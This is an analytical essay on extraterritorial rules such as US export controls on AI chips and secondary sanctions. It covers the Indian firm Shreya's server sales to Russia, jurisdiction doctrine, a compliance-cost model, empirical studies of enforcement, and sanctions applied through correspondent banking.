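# Compliance with AI rules that the local jurisdiction does not regard as wrongful

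## Rules that reach conduct lawful where it happens

An extraterritorial rule is a law that governs conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. Sanctions, export controls, competition law and data-protection law all contain such rules, and many of them apply to foreigners who have never been to the country that made them. They cause little trouble when both countries forbid the same thing. The hard cases arise when the conduct is lawful, or even respectable, where it happens. The enforcing state, meaning the state (or the European Union) that made the rule, then expects compliance from people who live and trade in another state. The police and courts of that other state, the local state, may see no reason to act.

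### Servers from Mumbai

Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) used trade records to trace 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Shreya Life Sciences, a mid-sized pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. According to TechSpot's summary, the servers went from India to two Russian trading firms between April and August 2024, and the records for 998 of them list Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work. The shipments were worth an estimated $300 million. The Decoder noted that the US and the EU both restrict the sale of these servers to Russia, while India considers the exports legal.

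On 30 October 2024 the US government put Shreya on its sanctions list, along with more than 270 other people and companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders* (2024), describes hundreds of shipments and values them at tens of millions of dollars, well under Bloomberg's estimate. The listing allows the US to freeze any assets Shreya has within American reach and to restrict visas.

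Three days later a spokesman for India's foreign ministry said that the transactions and companies were "not in violation of Indian laws", as The Wire reported. A junior foreign minister told parliament much the same in December, according to Conventus Law, and added that the exports complied with India's international obligations. India has its own export controls, including a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and belongs to three of the four main international export-control groups. Shreya had broken another country's rules but, on the ministry's account, none of India's.

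### Making a rule, judging under it, enforcing it

The Treasury had to act against Shreya from Washington because international law limits how a state can enforce its laws abroad. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) divides a state's legal authority, or jurisdiction, into the power to make law for people, property or conduct, the power to judge cases under that law, and the power to compel compliance. (Some scholars treat judging as part of enforcing.) A state's power to make law can extend well beyond its borders, but its power to compel compliance stops there. Without the local state's consent, an enforcing state may not arrest a suspect, search an office or seize a warehouse of servers in that state's territory.

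The classic authority for this asymmetry is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French mail steamer had collided with a Turkish coal ship, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer after the steamer reached Constantinople. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over events aboard a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it, but that a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and hold court proceedings concerning events abroad unless some rule forbids it. The second holding is known as the *Lotus* principle. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey, which shows the principle's practical limit.

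Modern doctrine is less generous. As Voetelink describes it, jurisdiction is territorial by default, and a state that legislates for conduct abroad must show a genuine connection with what it regulates. Four kinds of connection do most of the work:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including an act that begins abroad and ends at home. The textbook example is a shot that a gunman fires across a frontier.
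- **Effects.** US courts have held since the *Alcoa* antitrust case of 1945 that American law can cover foreign conduct, even conduct that is lawful where it occurs, if it has a substantial and intended effect on American commerce. Other states have largely come to accept this for cartels. Elsewhere it remains contentious.
- **Nationality.** A state may bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The EU's 2019 sanctions on cyber-attacks, for instance, apply to nationals of member states inside or outside the Union.
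- **Protection of the state.** Espionage, counterfeit currency and plots against the government fall under this heading whoever commits them. Lawyers read it narrowly, as covering key state interests and not foreign policy in general.

A few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, are open to any state to punish.

Shreya fits none of the four grounds comfortably. It is an Indian company that sold goods from India to Russian buyers, and the effect on American commerce is hard to see. The protective ground is the most promising, since the Treasury said that Russia wanted this technology for its weapons programmes. However, Voetelink doubts that this ground can support most US export controls, because they cover many items whose export would not endanger American security. US officials have traditionally relied instead on the American origin of the goods, but Voetelink objects that goods, unlike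 people and companies, have no nationality. In 1953, a Hong Kong court similarly held that American goods stored in Hong Kong were no longer subject to US jurisdiction.

These objections have had limited practical effect. Customary law has no rule requiring a state with a weak connection to give way to a state with a strong one, and no court routinely hears such complaints. A rule's reach depends mostly on what the enforcing state can do within its own territory.

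### The three practical hooks

What a state can do from home depends on whether the foreigner uses or wants something the state controls, usually a currency, a product or a market.

American authorities apply US law to foreign banks through dollar payments. When two foreign companies settle a deal in dollars, the payment usually passes through an account at a bank in the United States. The authorities treat this as conduct on US territory, and also argue that the foreign bank has caused an American bank to break the law. On this basis, the Dutch bank ING agreed in 2012 to pay $619 million, and BNP Paribas of France settled for $8.97 billion in 2014. Voetelink reports that much of the legal literature considers a payment's brief passage through New York between two foreign accounts too weak a connection to justify US jurisdiction.

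The second basis for applying rules abroad is a product's origin. US export controls "follow the part", so an American component stays under American rules after it leaves the country, and can stay under them inside a foreign machine. US officials have long applied these controls to foreigners. In 1953 they cut off a Dutch trading company from business with the United States for diverting antibiotics and insecticides. The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering goods made abroad with no American parts if the manufacturer used certain US technology or equipment. Since chip factories everywhere depend on some American tools, the rule allowed the US government to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

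Allied governments have mostly put up with US re-export rules, and Voetelink attributes this to consent. Foreign buyers sign end-user certificates and contracts in which they promise to follow the rules, so they are bound by their own agreement. He concedes that customers who depend on American suppliers can be forced to sign. In 1982 the European Community called such clauses a misuse of the freedom of contract. The consent argument also doesn't cover later buyers who never signed anything.

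Controls based on a product's origin work best when applied to the manufacturer, because the government imposing them then needs no officers in the destination country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) indicates that the company and its partners were still working out how to comply at the time.

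Market access is the broadest basis for applying rules to conduct abroad. The EU's data-protection regulation applies to a company anywhere in the world that offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there, and the EU's AI Act also binds some foreign developers. A company that dislikes the terms can stay out, but it gives up a very large market. Secondary sanctions also threaten a loss of access. They penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning state, and for most large companies the worst penalty is exclusion from American business and finance. Clifford Chance's *Red Flags and Blacklists* (2025) records that after the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, major Indian refiners stopped importing Russian oil or began to review and wind down their dealings.

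Exclusion has a respectable legal defence. No state has a general duty to let foreigners trade on its territory, so excluding them is an ordinary use of its sovereignty, whereas fines and prison terms need a real connection to the conduct. The distinction is legally sound. Voetelink sees merit in it but points out that losing the American market can hurt a company far more than a fine.

### Illegal, wrong, or none of their business

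In the Shreya case, asking whether India sees anything wrong with the sale combines three questions that can have different answers.

The ministry said the conduct did not break Indian law. It is much harder to establish whether people in India think it wrong. The Wire points out that India has never explicitly condemned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and has abstained on UN resolutions critical of Moscow, but diplomatic abstentions are weak evidence of what a trader or a newspaper reader in Mumbai thinks about sending servers to a country at war. A separate question is whether people believe the foreign rule-maker is entitled to be obeyed, apart from any penalty, which social scientists call legitimacy. India has long opposed sanctions that the UN has not imposed. That objection concerns who makes the rule, and it would stand even if everyone agreed that the sale was shameful.

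The ministry was more accommodating than that position suggests. Its spokesman said that officials were in touch with the US authorities and working to "sensitise" Indian companies to export-control rules, including new measures that might affect them. He did not repeat the objection to unilateral sanctions. The government denied any offence but still warned its exporters. The oil refiners could likewise change their purchases without conceding that buying Russian oil was wrong or that Washington had any right to a say in it.

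An enforcing state that misunderstands why the local population disagrees with it will probably pick the wrong remedy. Better evidence of harm might persuade people who doubt that the conduct is wrong, but it will do little to win over people who already agree about the harm and resent that the order comes from that state.

### Four local stances

How much help the enforcing state can expect depends on how the local government treats the conduct and the foreign rule.

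Sometimes the local state forbids the same conduct. Voetelink notes that US secondary sanctions on Iran at first caused no dispute with Europe because the UN and the EU had imposed almost identical measures. A European company that stayed out of Iran was obeying its own law. AI chips in South-East Asia may now be a partial example. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both states are investigating, though a local investigation need not rest on the same prohibition as the American one.

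The local state may also ignore the conduct, as India did with Shreya. India neither banned the exports nor told companies to go ahead with them. In such cases the local state doesn't prosecute, but the enforcing state meets no organised resistance.

More rarely, governments encourage their companies to defy such rules. In June 1982, after the imposition of martial law in Poland, the United States barred foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe if they used American technology under licence, even if that technology had not been controlled when they acquired it. European governments pressed their companies to keep delivering, and a Dutch court ordered Sensor, the local subsidiary of an American company, to honour its contract despite the US rule. The United States suspended several companies' rights to do business with it, and industry suffered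 badly, but protests and negotiations led it to lift the measures that November.

Finally, a local state may punish people for obeying the foreign rule. Britain took this power in its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, and the EU followed with its Blocking Regulation of 1996. Both are blocking laws, which forbid people to comply with specified foreign rules.

A government can change its stance on conduct that stays the same. Most nuclear-related sanctions on Iran ended after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and European companies resumed trading there. When the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, the EU added them to the Blocking Regulation. Within a few years, a European company's sales to Iran had gone from breaking EU law to being protected by EU law against US sanctions. Europe had cooperated with the United States earlier because the two agreed about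 Iran, and the cooperation ended when they no longer did.

### Whether such rules are justified

The case for extraterritorial rules rests first on harms that cross borders. A cartel that meets in one country can raise prices in fifty, and an export ban by one supplier achieves little if the buyer can turn to another. Treaties are slow and sometimes unobtainable. A state that waits for one leaves its residents exposed and puts off work that would benefit everybody, such as pursuing terrorists and pirates. Defenders also credit American and European competition law with making markets fairer well beyond the two jurisdictions. Self-interest is another motive, since a rule that binds foreign rivals keeps domestic companies from losing sales to them. This is a reason for some caution when a government says it is acting for the world.

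An opposing argument rests on the right of peoples to self-determination, which appears in the first article of the two main UN human-rights covenants. In its strictest form, the argument is that a people is entitled to choose the laws that govern it, and that a foreign legislature takes that choice away when it regulates conduct in that people's territory. Those bound by the rule cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it. Good intentions do not justify the rule, since colonial governments professed them too. The objection holds even if the rule goes unenforced, because people will change their behaviour to avoid trouble with a powerful state. Even on this argument, a state may bind its own nationals abroad, and it may apply norms that the other people has accepted by treaty or custom, such as the prohibition of torture.

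Critics also argue that states tend to apply their rules abroad after failing to persuade other states to adopt them, which weakens the claim that the rules express shared values. In the 2004 *Empagran* antitrust case, the US Supreme Court described imposing American policies that had not won acceptance abroad as "an act of legal imperialism". Any state can extend its law this way. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers speech by foreigners overseas, and the authorities used it to charge an American citizen who ran a campaign group in Washington. Russian prosecutors indicted the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court after the court issued a warrant for President Putin. A government that defends its own global rules by citing a connection to the conduct will have difficulty explaining why these cases are different.

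The self-determination argument sets a stricter test than most international lawyers accept as current law. They still require only a genuine connection between a state and what it regulates. Under the argument, European privacy rules for foreign companies would be illegitimate along with the Hong Kong statute, even though the European rules protect people inside the Union from what others do with their data. Those people are also a self-governing community, and their votes count for less if anyone abroad can undo the result. The alternatives that critics recommend also put pressure on foreign companies. If the EU confined itself to standards for imports, an exporter who depends on European customers would still have little choice but to comply.

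The argument for enforcing a rule abroad is therefore strongest when the conduct injures the enforcing state's own residents and the local state will not act, and weakest when all the significant effects stay in the local state. The Shreya sale lies between the two. The people most at risk from Russian weapons are Ukrainians, who cannot vote in the United States or India. Protecting them is a serious reason for the American rule, and India, as a UN member, has accepted the prohibition of aggressive war. But India never agreed to this embargo, and Russia's veto meant the Security Council was never going to order one.

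## Why people comply, and what changes when the rule is foreign

An exporter in Mumbai who hears about an American rule has to decide whether to follow it. Economists, following Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, analyse such decisions by comparing the gain from breaking the rule with the likely loss. Psychologists and sociologists add that many people obey laws they could safely break, because others would think badly of them or because they feel obliged. A single inequality can include all these motives, and separating them makes it easier to see which ones weaken when the rule comes from abroad.

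### The compliance condition

A firm complies when

d·c·F + e·M + S + L ≥ G

On the right, G is the gain from breaking the rule. On the left, d is the chance that the enforcing state detects the violation, c is the chance that it then collects a penalty, and F is the fine, so d·c·F is the expected fine. The chance that the firm loses access to a market is e, and M is that market's value to the firm. S is the social cost of a violation, such as lost reputation, customers or staff. L is the felt duty to obey, measured as the money the firm's managers would give up rather than break the rule.

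A hypothetical firm can earn $10 million from a forbidden sale and risks a $50 million fine. Nobody around it minds the sale and its managers feel no duty to obey, so S and L are both zero.

| Situation | d | c | Expected fine | e·M | Total cost | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of the firm's own state | 0.4 | 0.9 | $18m | 0 | $18m | $10m | Complies |
| Foreign rule, fine only | 0.1 | 0.2 | $1m | 0 | $1m | $10m | Violates |
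| Foreign rule, fine and exclusion | 0.1 | 0.2 | $1m | 0.1 × $200m = $20m | $21m | $10m | Complies |

The fine is the same in every row. The enforcing state has no inspectors abroad, so detection is a quarter as likely as at home. Its courts cannot seize the firm's local assets, so collection is less than a quarter as likely. Together, these reductions cut the expected fine to an eighteenth of its domestic level.

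Raising the fine is a poor remedy, because to secure compliance that way alone the enforcing state would have to set F at $500 million, fifty times what the firm stood to gain. Exclusion would work far more easily. The expected fine already contributes $1 million, so the threat of exclusion has to add only $9 million, and a 4.5 per cent chance of losing a $200 million market is enough. The enforcing state also needs no foreign help to shut a firm out of the state's own banks and markets, so a low c no longer matters, although a low d still does. The example sets e equal to d, which assumes that the state excludes every violator it catches.

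S can also be negative. Suppose local customers admire the firm for standing up to a foreign government, and their goodwill is worth $12 million to the firm. The total in the last row then drops from $21 million to $9 million, and the firm goes back to violating the rule.

The condition treats the firm as one person who knows the odds and doesn't mind risk, which is a big simplification. In a real company, the sales manager may collect the gain while the shareholders pay the fine, and a nervous compliance officer may turn down sales that the arithmetic would allow. The terms also affect one another. In particular, the chance of detection depends on whether the people around the firm are willing to report it, which depends on what they think of the rule.

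### Reports from partners

Police and regulators discover few violations on their own. In 2014 data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 42.2 per cent of detected frauds were first uncovered through tips, 16.0 per cent through management reviews, and 2.2 per cent by law enforcement agencies. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite these figures as the reason for building a mathematical model of enforcement around private reports.

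Tax evasion is one of the paper's running examples. Each person in the model has a preferred level of evasion and chooses an actual level before meeting a business partner at random. People are worse off when they depart from their own preference, when other people evade, and when their conduct differs from their partner's, because two firms struggle to disguise a transaction they report differently. A social norm in this model is the pattern of behaviour people expect from others.

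In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, the law sets a cap on evasion. The government detects some violations itself, and a violator's partner may report those it misses. A reported violator pays a fine and must reduce evasion to the cap. The model assumes that only law-abiding people can report, because an investigation would also expose a reporter who had broken the law. In the basic version, a law-abiding person always reports a violation the government has missed, because this reduces the harm she suffers and brings her partner's conduct closer to her own.

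A violator's risk therefore depends on how many other people obey. If the government notices a fraction q of violations unaided, and a share p of the population breaks the law, then

d = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Suppose q is 5 per cent. A violator's chance of being caught is then 90.5 per cent in a society where one person in ten breaks the law, and 14.5 per cent in a society where nine in ten do. With the fine and the home collection rate from the earlier example, the expected fine is about $41 million in the first society and $6.5 million in the second. The firm that stands to gain $10 million from a violation therefore obeys the law in the first society and breaks it in the second, although the law, the courts and the fine are the same in both.

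Because of this feedback, one law can produce several stable outcomes. If the fine exceeds a threshold, only full compliance is stable. Below the threshold, full compliance is still possible, because a lone violator among law-abiding people is certain to meet someone who reports. But widespread lawbreaking is also possible under the same law and fine, because each person violates when so few others are in a position to report.

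When many people already break the law, tightening the cap can increase total evasion. Obeying becomes more burdensome, so more people stop. Those who still obey evade less than before, but those who start breaking the law evade more because the cap no longer restrains them. Higher fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain go further, because they expect to get away with it only when they meet another violator, and the remaining violators are more extreme.

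There is an exception when a partner's conduct does a person enough harm. A stricter law then makes her more likely to obey, because she wants to remain able to report it. But many extraterritorial rules protect people elsewhere. Servers bound for Russia do no obvious damage to a freight agent or distributor in Mumbai, so he has little reason of his own to report them. Under the model, tightening such a rule would therefore increase the number of violators.

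In a second version of the model, people choose their conduct once, then deal first with someone from the older generation and later with someone from the younger one. Suppose a strict law arrives suddenly in a society that had no effective law before. Older people are exempt from it and free to report young lawbreakers. But they prefer partners who behave in a familiar way, and a report would force a young partner down to a legal cap far below their own habits. The young therefore expect no reports, and all of them ignore the law. Some people in later generations obey, but lawbreaking never disappears.

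If the government reaches the same cap in small steps, everyone eventually complies with the law that failed when it came all at once. Each step requires only a small change, so the young comply, and their conduct becomes the norm to which the next generation adjusts. Acemoglu and Jackson prove this contrast for a special case, in which official detection is rare and people care a great deal about matching their partners and take their cue only from the generation before. In a column on the research, they give smoking bans as a real example. Governments banned smoking in restaurants, cinemas and bars, then in shared offices, then in private ones, and attitudes shifted along the way.

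Two extensions of the model matter for traders under a foreign rule. In the first, a society has several laws, and an excessively strict one weakens the others because people who have broken it can no longer safely report anything. If a foreign rule turned most of a trading community into violators, the enforcing state might therefore receive fewer tips about much worse conduct. In the second, people choose their partners, as smugglers do, and the more easily lawbreakers can find one another, the less they have to fear from reports.

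### A few large firms

The model's result depends on how far a law departs from local habits, not on whether the law is foreign, and a domestic law can depart just as far. Acemoglu and Jackson do mention British laws that went unenforced in the colonies because they contradicted local norms. They also cite American civil-rights law, which quickly changed conduct in the South despite strong local resistance. That example counts against simply preferring gradual change, but the federal government had its own courts and officers in the South, and an enforcing state has none in another state's territory.

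The model describes a large population of similar people, so several of its assumptions fail in a trade with a handful of large firms. Manufacturers, distributors and banks choose their partners and often keep them for years. This helps violators who can find discreet partners, but it also means one honest supplier may see a large share of all the deals.

Reports can also come from outside the violator's business circle. Bloomberg's reporters traced the servers from Mumbai through trade records. Any of a company's employees can talk too, including those who took part. The assumption that lawbreakers stay silent fails once a government offers them immunity or money. Acemoglu and Jackson find that amnesty greatly increases reporting in their model, and they mention a former banker at UBS, the Swiss bank, whom the US tax authority paid $104 million for exposing a tax-evasion scheme. Rewards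 for tips about chip smuggling are based on the same reasoning.

The people in the model also take everyone else's conduct as given. A dominant manufacturer cannot, because its own policy largely sets the norm for its distributors and customers. It does not need to wait for a new generation either, because management can change the sales department's rules in a week. If a government tightens an export limit in stages, buyers can stockpile between stages. Gradual tightening therefore looks most promising for rules that bind many small traders or ordinary users, and the model gives little reason to go slowly with rules that bind a few manufacturers.

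### Obeying when nobody can collect

The social cost S and the felt duty L are hard to measure, because people who feel obliged to obey a law usually also face a penalty for breaking it. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied United Nations diplomats in New York, who had diplomatic immunity. The city could ticket their cars as usual but could not make them pay.

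Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Kuwait's mission averaged 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and Egypt's 141, while the missions of Norway, Sweden and Japan had none. If only penalties mattered, diplomats from every country should have parked wherever they liked. Across 149 countries, diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. Moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets, and the pattern held after Fisman and Miguel allowed for national income and region.

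Everyone in the study was subject to the same parking rules in the same city, so these differences must have come largely from habits and norms that the diplomats brought with them. Those habits weakened over time, and unpaid tickets became more frequent the longer a diplomat stayed in New York. Diplomats seem to have learned that nothing happened to them if they didn't pay. The proportional increase was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level.

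In October 2002 the US State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city did this to vehicles from 30 countries as a warning to others, and unpaid violations then fell by about 98 per cent. The city still could not compel a diplomat to pay a fine, but it could now withdraw something diplomats needed, which makes the new penalty closer to e·M than to d·c·F.

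The before-and-after comparison has no control group, but the fall was so large and sudden that another explanation is hard to find. The data also include only tickets still unpaid after about a hundred days, so some diplomats may have kept parking illegally and just started paying their tickets. An estimate that adds the paid tickets on record still implies a fall of roughly 97 per cent.

The study isolates the effect of enforcement but does not show how a rule's foreign origin affects compliance. The diplomats were foreigners, but the rule was the law of the place where they parked, and few of them can have come from countries where drivers may lawfully block a fire hydrant. In *Cultures of Corruption*, the 2006 version of the work, Fisman and Miguel reported a more relevant result, that officials from countries with less favourable views of the United States committed significantly more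 violations. They no longer stressed this finding in the published article, because it did not hold up in their main statistical model and the opinion data covered only 42 countries. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that people break rules because they resent the rule-maker.

The best-known argument for a strong L is in the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and littering. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they broke fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. He traced legitimacy to fair procedure, arguing that people accept decisions that go against them if the authorities listen to them and treat them with respect. If Tyler is right, a foreign rule-maker starts at a disadvantage, because local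 traders cannot vote for it, seldom meet its officials, and have few chances to give their side.

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in 2017. They accepted that fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but not that research had shown fair treatment to cause legitimacy, or legitimacy to cause compliance. A strict upbringing might make someone both respect the police and obey the law. Causation might also run the other way, since people who break the law have more unpleasant encounters with the police. To test for causation, researchers would have to change how officials treat people and then measure whether those people commit fewer offences, and very few had done so.

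This criticism leaves the size of L unknown, even for citizens under their own government. There is even less evidence for companies under a foreign government, since Tyler's respondents were individuals talking about their own city. The restraint of the Norwegian diplomats doesn't settle the question either, because they may have felt a duty towards New York or simply disliked parking illegally anywhere. An enforcing state would do better to plan as if L were close to zero and treat any sense of duty among foreign firms as a bonus.

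### Rules that follow a firm abroad

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention provides a test with real companies and a real extraterritorial rule. Its members, mostly rich democracies, promise to make it a crime at home for their companies to bribe officials abroad. Other members then review each government's performance, and no single country can block a report. The early reviews, from the late 1990s, looked mainly at legal texts and how governments applied them. A third phase, which began in 2010, examines whether governments punish offenders, and its reports describe individual cases in detail.

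Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used an annual business survey to study foreign firms in Vietnam. Asking firms directly about bribes would have misled the researchers. Among firms from member countries, the share that refused to answer a direct question about unofficial payments rose from about 26 to 33 per cent once the third phase began, so a drop in admitted bribery might have meant only that firms had become more careful about what they said.

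Jensen and Malesky used a list experiment. A random half of the firms saw a list of three harmless things that companies do to speed up their registration, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same three plus a fourth, paying an informal charge. Each firm stated only how many items applied to it, so no firm had to admit to paying a bribe. The average was 1.629 for the short list and 1.882 for the long one. Since only one item differed, the gap implies that about 25 per cent of firms had paid a bribe to register.

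They then compared firms registered before the third phase with firms registered after it. Among firms from member countries, bribery fell by eight percentage points from about 30 per cent. Among firms from other countries, it rose from 21 to nearly 27 per cent. With controls for industry and firm characteristics, bribery among member-country firms fell by 19 points relative to the rest. A comparison of Japanese and South Korean firms with Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, all from rich Asian economies, showed a relative fall of 21 points.

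The relative figures need careful interpretation. According to Jensen and Malesky, the actual decline in bribery came from a small set of firms whose home governments enforce the convention. Firms from lax member countries such as Japan and South Korea, which hardly prosecute foreign bribery, bribed about as often as before while their competitors bribed more. Jensen and Malesky conjecture that fear for their reputation kept these firms from doing the same. In terms of the compliance condition, the expected fine rose for a few firms, and for many others only S changed.

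The method also assumes that, without the convention, bribery by member-country firms would have risen as much as it did among their competitors. That assumption is doubtful if the convention itself pushed the competitors towards bribery, a possibility Jensen and Malesky raise in their summary of the work. Vietnamese officials may have demanded more bribes from firms outside the convention to replace lost income, or the convention may have driven member-country investors away and left some sectors less competitive. A general rise in bribery in Vietnam would also fit the data.

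In a follow-up study, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) examined "regulatory leakage", in which the regulated conduct declines among those a rule covers and increases among those it does not. According to the Duke Center for International Development, the increase among outsiders was large enough to cancel the reduction among members. If so, the convention changed who paid bribes in Vietnam but did little to reduce bribery overall. Any extraterritorial rule that binds only some competitors carries the same risk.

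Bribery is illegal in Vietnam, and each firm was answering to the law of its own country. The study therefore cannot show how a firm reacts to the law of a state with which it has no ties. It does show that pressure from a company's home country can change what the company does in a place where the forbidden practice is common and local enforcement is weak.

### Foreign origin by itself

A clean test would hold the conduct, the penalty and the chance of detection fixed and vary only who made the rule. None of these studies does that, but research on borrowed legal systems and on public reactions to foreign criticism comes closer.

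*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) compared 49 countries. Ten of them, including England, France and Germany, had largely developed their own formal legal systems. The other 39 had taken theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The paper called a borrowing country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the basic principles. Japan counted as receptive because it adapted the law, studying foreign codes at length before using a German model that left room for Japanese custom. Colombia, by contrast, copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly.

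They scored each country on how well its legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, combining ratings of its courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. The 28 unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the countries with home-grown law. Receptive borrowers, where the law suited the people who had to use it, did not differ measurably from the countries with home-grown law. A separate set of ratings for 1997–98 showed a larger gap for the unreceptive countries, 0.87 standard deviations.

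This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to spread a rule, but the evidence is fragile. Whether a country counts as receptive is a matter of judgement. The receptive group includes Australia and Canada, where European settlers brought English law with them, and those countries differ from Colombia or Indonesia in many other ways. Berkowitz and colleagues tried to control for such differences using membership of the OECD, the group of mostly rich economies that later sponsored the bribery convention. However, only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members, compared with 18 of the other 21. With so little overlap, the data can hardly separate the effect of good reception from whatever else made countries prosperous and well governed.

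By the time anyone has to obey a borrowed law, it is also a local law that local judges apply and local police enforce. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens after a state adopts a foreign rule than about a rule that another state enforces from outside.

Public reactions to foreign pressure bear on the second situation, and on S in particular. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) argues that governments that control what their citizens hear from abroad deliberately pass on some foreign criticism of their human-rights record. According to the paper, citizens who hear that a foreign power is attacking their country begin to think more about defending the nation and less about the individual victims, and they become more satisfied with how their own government behaves.

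A real event in China supports the same conclusion. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* treats President Obama's 2011 meeting with the Dalai Lama as a natural experiment and tracks Chinese public opinion around that date. The meeting was meant to put pressure on the Chinese government, but it improved the government's standing at home by significantly increasing the public's belief that China was democratic.

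The reaction is not always hostile. In a later article, Gruffydd-Jones points to survey experiments in which people who learned of international criticism became more likely to disapprove of their government's behaviour and to call for reform. His own *Call Me By Your Name* (2025) reports two survey experiments in China that used news about racial discrimination in the United States, which the Communist Party likes to publicise. The news gave the regime a substantial propaganda benefit, but it also made respondents more supportive of minority rights and more critical of China's own record, so people can come to support a principle more even while thinking less of the foreign government that promotes it.

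These studies compare people who heard about foreign pressure, or about wrongdoing abroad, with people who heard nothing, so they don't isolate the effect of foreign origin. The same criticism from a Chinese newspaper might also have changed opinions. The studies also measure attitudes, not compliance. No respondent was deciding whether to sell a server or risk a fine, and a trader who resents American pressure may still obey because he needs dollars. But for a firm that sells to the local public, such attitudes can determine whether S is positive or negative.

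Enforcing states have some influence over whether compliance seems respectable abroad, but their incentives don't always favor using it well. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home* notes that a growing body of work finds backlash against criticism by governments, and looks to approval from their own voters to explain why they persist. A public denunciation may therefore help a government at home while making compliance less respectable abroad. Quiet contacts, like those India's foreign ministry described after the Shreya listing, give the local government less to rally people against and let exporters change course without appearing to give in.

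## How sanctions make foreign firms comply

American sanctions can change what a foreign firm does even where its own government forbids nothing. They reach foreign firms largely through banks. An exporter who resents American rules still needs a bank to get paid, and most international banks need dollars, which they normally obtain through banks in the United States.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

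Primary sanctions cover conduct with some link to the United States. They bind American citizens and companies, and foreigners who use American goods, territory or banks. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them and keeps a list of people and companies whose assets Americans must freeze. The authorities can fine or prosecute a foreigner who breaches these sanctions.

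Secondary sanctions don't require a link to the United States. The United States can cut a Turkish bank off from its financial system for handling a payment in lira for a sanctioned Russian arms maker.

The line between primary and secondary sanctions is blurred. Taché's report to the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2026), notes that OFAC considers the use of the dollar alone a sufficient link to the United States, so primary sanctions already cover much of the business between foreigners.

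### From a payment to a refusal

Suppose a manufacturer in Istanbul sells machine parts to a Russian buyer for dollars. Its Turkish bank has an account at a New York bank, which sends and receives dollars for the Turkish bank, an arrangement called correspondent banking. When the buyer pays, a message describing the payment passes from bank to bank, and the New York bank runs it through a filter. Such filters look for the names of embargoed countries, names on OFAC's list, and other words or numbers that suggest a sanctioned party, according to the court papers in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014). If the filter finds a match, the New York bank can block the payment.

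If the payment gets through and the authorities later discover it, they can penalise the Turkish bank or cut it off from its New York account. Without such an account, the bank could not make ordinary dollar payments for any of its customers. If the bank earns $50,000 a year from the manufacturer and $100 million from all its dollar business, a one-in-2,000 chance of losing the dollar business is an expected loss equal to its earnings from the manufacturer.

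The manufacturer might make $10 million on the sale and gladly run a much larger risk, but the bank doesn't share that profit. The bank now makes the decision, and in the compliance condition its gain G is tiny and its market M is huge. Sanctions aimed at banks can therefore work on traders who would ignore the same threat made directly to them.

The bank therefore refuses the payment or closes the account. The manufacturer can look for another bank, ask to be paid in another currency, or drop the buyer. Taché reports that banks and insurers also regularly add contract clauses that let them cancel a client's credit or account if the client fails to respect US sanctions. A French company that signs such a contract has a contractual reason to follow American rules that French law does not impose on it.

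### BNP Paribas

BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, received the largest penalty for breaking US sanctions. In 2014 it pleaded guilty to moving at least $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba between 2004 and 2012.

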